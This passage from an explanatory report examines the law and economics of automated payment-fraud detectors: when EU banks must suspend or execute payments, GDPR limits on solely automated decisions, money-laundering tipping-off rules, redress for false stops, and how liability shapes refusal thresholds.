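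These reports do not show that the tool could move money by itself, or that it belonged to a fraud-detection system, so the case is only indirect evidence about detectors. But a detector with authority to act is also trusted software with wide access, which is another reason to keep its list of permitted actions short. If thieves take over a detector that can approve payments or add recipients to a trusted list, they can use it to let a theft through.

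Binance rebuilt the affected systems and withdrew the engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. It said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets within two days, which protects customers but does not mean that it recovered the stolen coins. An organisation can limit such losses in advance with a cap on outgoing value that neither the detector nor the engineers who maintain it can change alone. The cap should apply to approvals as well as refusals, since a captured detector may do most harm by approving too much.

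### How much to reveal

Fraudsters will stay below a bank's exact thresholds if it publishes them, but if it reveals nothing, a customer whose payment it refuses cannot tell what went wrong or what evidence would help. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because fraudsters can find a fixed limit by probing, as Amazon's researchers expected.

Public rules and records can help traders. Stock exchanges publish their halt rules because traders need to plan for them. Hyperliquid's public records let attackers see which positions are close to liquidation, but Chitra also used them to work out that the exchange had taken too much from winning traders. A bank's customers could not make that calculation if its rules and records were secret.

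A bank can decide whether to tell a customer each reason for a refusal by asking how hard it would be for a fraudster to get round it. A fraudster can easily get round "the amount is above €1,850" by asking for €1,800. "The receiving account is nine days old" is harder to get round, because an older account takes time to build up or money to buy. The bank could tell the customer who wanted to send €1,900 that the receiving account was new, without giving her the score or the threshold. She could then ask the landlord for a contract or proof of ownership, which would help her whether or not the flat was real. An independent auditor could see the full rules and check that the bank gives customers the actual reasons for its refusals.

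## Legal duties to stop, limits on stopping, and redress

European banks will soon be legally required to stop payments they have good reason to suspect, and not to refuse payments without good reason. Both duties are in the same article of the Payment Services Regulation, a European Union law that replaces much of the 2015 payments directive. Data protection law also limits the decisions software can make alone, and money-laundering law restricts what a bank may tell the customer afterwards.

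### A law that is agreed but not yet in force

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the Regulation in November 2025. The final text, from April 2026, is in the Council of the EU's *Confirmation of the final compromise text* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

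The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). When Berryman wrote on 2 November, Parliament still had to hold its final vote. The chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without changes.

The Regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months after that. If the EU published it at the end of January 2027, banks would have to comply from about November 2028. The wording and article numbers below come from the April text, and lawyers may still renumber the articles.

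Until then the 2015 directive applies. It normally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but not one that a fraudster persuaded her to authorise. The new Regulation makes banks pay in some of those cases too.

### When a bank must stop a payment

Article 83 requires the payer's bank to check every payment for fraud before executing it, and the recipient's bank to do so before making the money available. Both must consider at least the amount, known fraud scenarios, lists of stolen credentials, signs of malware and abnormal use of the bank's own app. The article sets no minimum recall and no limit on false stops. The European Banking Authority is to draft technical standards for the monitoring.

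A bank that skips the check is liable if the payer loses money. The payer's bank must also refund her if it cannot show her that both banks monitored the payment. A log entry with the score, the time and the decision is therefore legal evidence. A bank that deletes its logs after a month might have to refund a fraudulent payment that it had checked.

Article 65 requires the payer's bank to suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons to suspect that the transaction is fraudulent". The bank must then tell the customer what risk it sees, ask for any information that would help, and decide whether to execute the payment. For an ordinary transfer, it has until the end of the next business day, unless money-laundering law requires a longer stop. If the bank had such reasons and let the payment through, the customer bears none of the loss, even if she was careless, unless she was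 part of the fraud.

Instant euro transfers must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank doesn't have to contact the customer before deciding. It must still decide, using its monitoring and any other information it has, and must notify the customer of a refusal within the same ten seconds. No analyst can review a case that quickly, so in practice the Regulation requires a closed loop for instant transfers, although it does not use that term.

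| Situation | What the bank must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The payment meets the contract's conditions and gives no good reason for suspicion | Execute it | The customer can claim under contract law |
| The payer's bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud | Suspend it, then execute or refuse | The payer bears no loss |
| The recipient's bank has objectively justified reasons | It may return the money but does not have to | No specific penalty |
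| The recipient's bank has "clear and incontrovertible" reasons | Return the money | The payer bears no loss |
| A fraudster posed as the customer's bank, using the bank's own channels | Refund the customer or justify a refusal within 15 business days | She can take the dispute to an outside body |

The detector scored the €1,900 transfer to a nine-day-old account at 0.93. If the bank releases the payment and the landlord turns out to be a fraudster, the customer can argue that the bank should have suspended it, because the score and the age of the account gave good reason for suspicion.

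If instead a man using what looked like the bank's telephone number had claimed to be from its security department and persuaded her to pay, she would not need that argument. Article 59 would entitle her to a full refund even if the payment had looked normal, provided she promptly told the bank and the police. The bank could refuse only if it proved that she had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

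For such a dispute, the Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggest considering whether the bank gave "clear, specific and bespoke warnings" and whether the customer disregarded them. This gives banks a reason to write better warnings, but also to show more of them than customers will read.

### What counts as good reason

Under the Regulation, an unusual payment "shall not by itself constitute objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud". A bank also may not stop a payment solely because the recipient's name does not match the account number. The first rule matters most for automatic systems, because many detectors measure how far a payment departs from the customer's habits. If a detector looks only for unusual behaviour, a bank can use it to select payments for further checks but not to justify refusing them.

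The Regulation does not set a probability of fraud that counts as "objectively justified reasons", so it is unclear whether a stop recommended by the threshold formula would meet the legal test. Under the Brazilian cost assumptions used earlier, a bank should stop a payment the size of an average fraud claim if the probability of fraud is above 4.3%. At 5%, nineteen in twenty such payments are legitimate. A court could decide that this probability justifies suspicion, which requires less than a finding of fraud. It could also decide that a bank may suspend such a payment to ask questions but may not refuse it.

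A bank is legally safer if it can cite specific facts. Under the recitals, banks should consider the circumstances of the individual payment together with their wider knowledge of fraud. A score of 0.93 summarises those circumstances without stating any of them, but a judge can assess a reason such as "the account is nine days old and two people have reported its owner".

The higher standard for the recipient's bank is meant to avoid "excessive de-risking practices", the recitals' term for banks dropping customers who look risky. In the recitals, "clear and incontrovertible" means strong, consistent and undisputed evidence "without plausible alternative explanation". Few detectors could meet that standard from a pattern of payments, though reports from several unconnected victims come closer. Brazil's rules have also lacked an objective line between their two levels of suspicion.

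### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

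A company might try to avoid these rules by having a person sign off on every score. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting secret. It also argued that the lenders took the decisions.

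The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the outcome, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

A fraud score can play the same role. If a bank's analyst nearly always refuses payments that a supplier scores above 0.90, then on the reasoning in SCHUFA the supplier has taken the decision. If analysts refuse 98 of every 100 payments the supplier flags, the bank will find it hard to argue that they decide independently, although independent analysts could refuse just as many if the detector were very accurate. To show independence, the bank would need other evidence, such as records of what the analysts looked up and why they released the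 other two.

### A blocked payment and a closed account

When software refuses a payment with nobody involved, the decision is clearly automated, but it is harder to judge whether the effect is significant. Refusing a payment for coffee surely isn't significant, because the customer can pay another way. Refusing the €1,900 deposit may be, if she loses the flat as a result. The bank cannot judge this by the amount alone, since €40 for a prescription can matter more than €1,900 for a holiday.

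The Payment Services Regulation makes this question less important for payments. Its recitals allow a refusal or suspension based solely on automated processing only with suitable measures to protect the customer's rights and interests, with no exception for small payments. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not create duties by themselves, and these do not list the measures. Article 65 provides some of them, including reasons for the refusal and, "where applicable", a procedure for correcting it, but does not guarantee human review.

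Closing an account clearly has legal effects, because it ends a contract and can leave someone unable to receive wages or pay rent. If software closes the account without human involvement, the bank must rely on one of the three exceptions. It might argue that fraud checks are necessary for the contract, but it would have to explain why it needed to close the account immediately when a two-hour freeze and a phone call could have protected the money.

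Information from other banks makes wrongful closures more likely, because a bank may act on another bank's mistake. The Payment Services Regulation requires banks to share data about payments they have good reason to suspect, and they may keep the data they receive for up to five years after the suspected fraud. But a bank may not end its relationship with a customer or refuse a new one solely on the basis of such data "without having assessed that information". According to the recitals, closing an account requires a detailed investigation. A bank whose software automatically closed every account on a shared list would break this rule, even if the list were usually right.

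Article 22 protects only individuals. A company like Railway, whose cloud account Google suspended by mistake, could not invoke it and would have to rely on its contract. The duty not to refuse payments without reason also applies to business customers.

### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions with significant effects, but they still need one when they use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

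In return, a company must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest the outcome. A British bank may therefore let software freeze accounts first and offer human review afterwards. This suits instant payments, but the customer gets help only after the freeze has begun to cause harm.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Whether the child benefit rollout fits that definition depends on what counts as "meaningful". HMRC could say that its staff suspended every payment by hand, but a claimant could answer that the staff added nothing to the match between two databases. The rollout began before the new provisions took effect, so a court would judge it under the old ones.

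In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword the right as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help a bank defend an automatic block, because analysts could in principle review most payments. The existing wording applies unless Parliament and the member states approve the change.

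### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, and Green's doubts about oversight rules apply directly to this requirement.

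Most fraud detectors are exempt from Article 14 because the Act lists software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. Article 14 therefore applies to a score used to deny someone a loan, but not to a fraud score used to block a rent payment. A bank that used the same score for both purposes would probably lose the exemption.

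Under the Act, AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public benefits counts as high-risk. However, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple match between benefit claims and passenger records might fall outside it.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including those for credit scoring and benefits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the amended text before relying on either date. The postponement changes little for a bank's fraud detector, because the high-risk duties would not apply to it.

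### Notice, reasons and a deadline

A customer can challenge a false stop only if she knows that it happened and why, and can get an answer while it still matters. If she wins, she needs her money or account back, and sometimes compensation for losses the stop caused.

The Payment Services Regulation covers notice and reasons fairly well for the payer, but less well for the recipient. The payer's bank must give the payer specific reasons for refusing a payment, and cannot charge for the refusal if the cause was suspected fraud. When the recipient's bank returns a suspicious payment, the Council of the EU's text requires it to inform the payer's bank, which informs the payer. The same provisions don't require anyone to inform the recipient, so an honest landlord whose bank returned a deposit would have to hear about it from the tenant. In Brazil, by contrast, the receiving bank must tell its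 customer when it blocks incoming money.

The reasons given for an automated decision must be specific enough for the person affected to respond to them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by a woman in Austria after a mobile phone company refused her a contract of about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. A bank could handle its fraud thresholds in the same way.

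Brazil has set the strictest deadline. Under the September 2026 resolution described by Zeimarani and colleagues, a customer who contests a fraud marking gets a decision within seven days. Article 65 of the European Regulation sets no deadline for correcting a refusal. Under the 2015 directive, payment firms normally have 15 business days, or about three weeks, to answer a complaint.

Seven days is a long wait for a customer with a payment due tomorrow, even though a marking otherwise lasts five years. The seven days also start only when the customer complains, which she may not do until a payment fails. A bank could use one procedure to decide within hours whether to release an urgent payment, and a slower one to decide whether to remove the marking. Under the faster procedure, it could allow payments for rent and groceries up to a limit while it investigates the rest.

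### Reasons that a bank may not give

Money-laundering law complicates this because it forbids banks to alert people they have reported to the authorities. This ban on "tipping off" is meant to stop launderers from moving the money or destroying evidence, and breaking it can be a crime.

In European law, the ban also affects ordinary fraud. Because criminals launder the proceeds of fraud, the recitals of the Payment Services Regulation state that a bank that suspects a payment is fraudulent must also report it under the money-laundering rules. When a bank refuses a payment, it can therefore have both a duty to give the customer specific reasons and a duty not to reveal that it has reported the payment.

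The recitals are meant to separate the two. The bank may explain the risk in the payment, but it may not disclose that it has made or is considering a report, or that anyone is analysing one. When the recipient's bank returns the money, the payer learns that this happened "due to measures aimed at fraud prevention", but not whether there was a report.

This works well if the customer is the likely victim, but badly if the customer is the suspect. The bank can tell a likely victim that the receiving account is new without helping the recipient, unless she passes it on. A man whose account receives money from four victims may be a mule, or he may have sold four bicycles to people whose own accounts were hijacked. To clear himself, he has to know which payments the bank is asking about, but a real mule would learn from the same information what the bank has found.

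The secrecy is also partly a formality. If a bank tells a customer that it refused a payment because it suspected fraud, and the customer knows that banks must report such suspicions, he can guess that a report exists.

A bank risks prosecution if it tells a customer too much but usually only a complaint if it tells them too little, so it has a reason to withhold explanations even when the ban does not require it. One remedy would be to let someone outside the fraud team, such as an ombudsman, see the whole file and decide whether the restriction is justified, without telling the customer what is in it. Another is to limit how long the bank may stay silent, since a week of secrecy to protect an investigation is easier to defend than secrecy that lasts as long as a five-year marking.

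### Who pays for a false stop

If a European bank suspends a payment and then refuses it, it must restore the customer's account to its earlier state. A customer who loses a flat because the bank stopped her €1,900 payment gets the money back, but not the flat.

Compensation for the flat is much less certain. The Regulation makes banks pay the charges and interest caused by late or failed payments. But under Article 65 a refused order is "deemed not to have been received" for the purposes of these rules, so, read literally, the bank owes nothing under them. A court might decide that Article 65 protects the bank only if the refusal was justified. Another article excludes liability where the law required the bank to act as it did, and a bank could invoke it whenever it suspected fraud. Any further compensation depends on national contract law.

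Two provisions favour the customer. Article 65 begins with the duty to execute authorised payments, and it requires the bank to prove that it did not breach "this Article". Read literally, this requires the bank to justify a refusal as well as a failure to stop a fraud. The GDPR also allows people to claim compensation for damage from a breach, including distress, so an automatic refusal without proper safeguards could give rise to a claim. Neither claim would justify the cost of a lawyer if the only harm was a delayed grocery payment.

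### Does one-sided liability cause too many stops?

Critics of strict liability for fraud can argue that it makes banks stop too many payments. The argument assumes that banks pay for the frauds they miss, do not bear most of the harm from false stops, and set their thresholds to keep their own costs low. It also assumes that banks cannot cheaply build a detector that makes fewer errors of both kinds. If they could, more liability would lead to better detection instead of more refusals.

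The Regulation's text gives the first two premises considerable support. But when the bank misses a fraud, the customer generally bears the loss if monitoring turned up nothing suspicious and nobody impersonated the bank. The table shows how this changes the best threshold for a bank that considers only its own costs. It uses the €1,900 transfer and the earlier assumption that a false stop costs the bank €50. The last column adds an invented rule that the bank must pay the customer €200 for each false stop.

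| Share of missed frauds that the bank refunds | Threshold without compensation for false stops | Threshold with €200 compensation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20.8% | 56.8% |

Whether the bank's 2.6% threshold is too low depends on how much false stops harm customers. If a typical false stop adds €20 of lost time and annoyance for the customer, the right threshold is about 3.6%, close to the bank's own. If the customer loses a flat, it is about 52%, as calculated earlier. One-sided liability therefore does the most damage when a false stop is unusually harmful and the bank cannot tell. This is a good reason to ask customers whether a held payment is urgent, but a weaker reason to lower liability across the board.

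The Regulation could also give banks an incentive to use weaker detectors. A bank is liable if it ignored good reasons for suspicion that its monitoring produced, and a weaker detector produces fewer of them. The duty to monitor and the technical standards should prevent a bank from choosing a poor detector on purpose, but only if supervisors check how well the detectors work.

The usual reply to the argument is that banks lose business when they annoy customers. Someone whose card is declined at the till uses another, and Visa's figures suggest that repeated declines drive customers away. Complaints also cost money to handle, and a large number of them may draw the attention of the bank's supervisor.

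These pressures work best for cards, because most people can switch to another card in seconds, and worst for frozen accounts, whose owners may be unable to move their money at all. A customer with a large balance gets a quicker answer than one with €80. Someone whose name is on a shared list of suspects may find other banks equally unwilling to take them on. Customers cannot choose a bank for its low rate of false stops, because banks do not publish their rates. Switching also achieves little if every bank faces the same liability and tightens its rules at the same time.

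The Regulation requires banks to report fraud data at least once a year, including the frauds they refunded and the refunds they refused. The list does not mention refused payments that turned out to be legitimate, so this gap in the statistics will remain unless the technical standards add them.

Such a count would also help settle the argument about incentives. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. If the incentive argument is right, false stops should have risen after that date, most of all at banks that had previously reimbursed least. Testing this would require figures from before and after the change, including a followed-up random sample of refused payments.

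Fixed compensation would correct the incentive more directly, but people could provoke refusals to collect the €200, for example by sending odd amounts to new accounts. A smaller payment, due only when the bank misses a deadline for answering a complaint, would be harder to exploit. It would also give the bank a reason to correct mistakes quickly, which matters more to many customers than the money.
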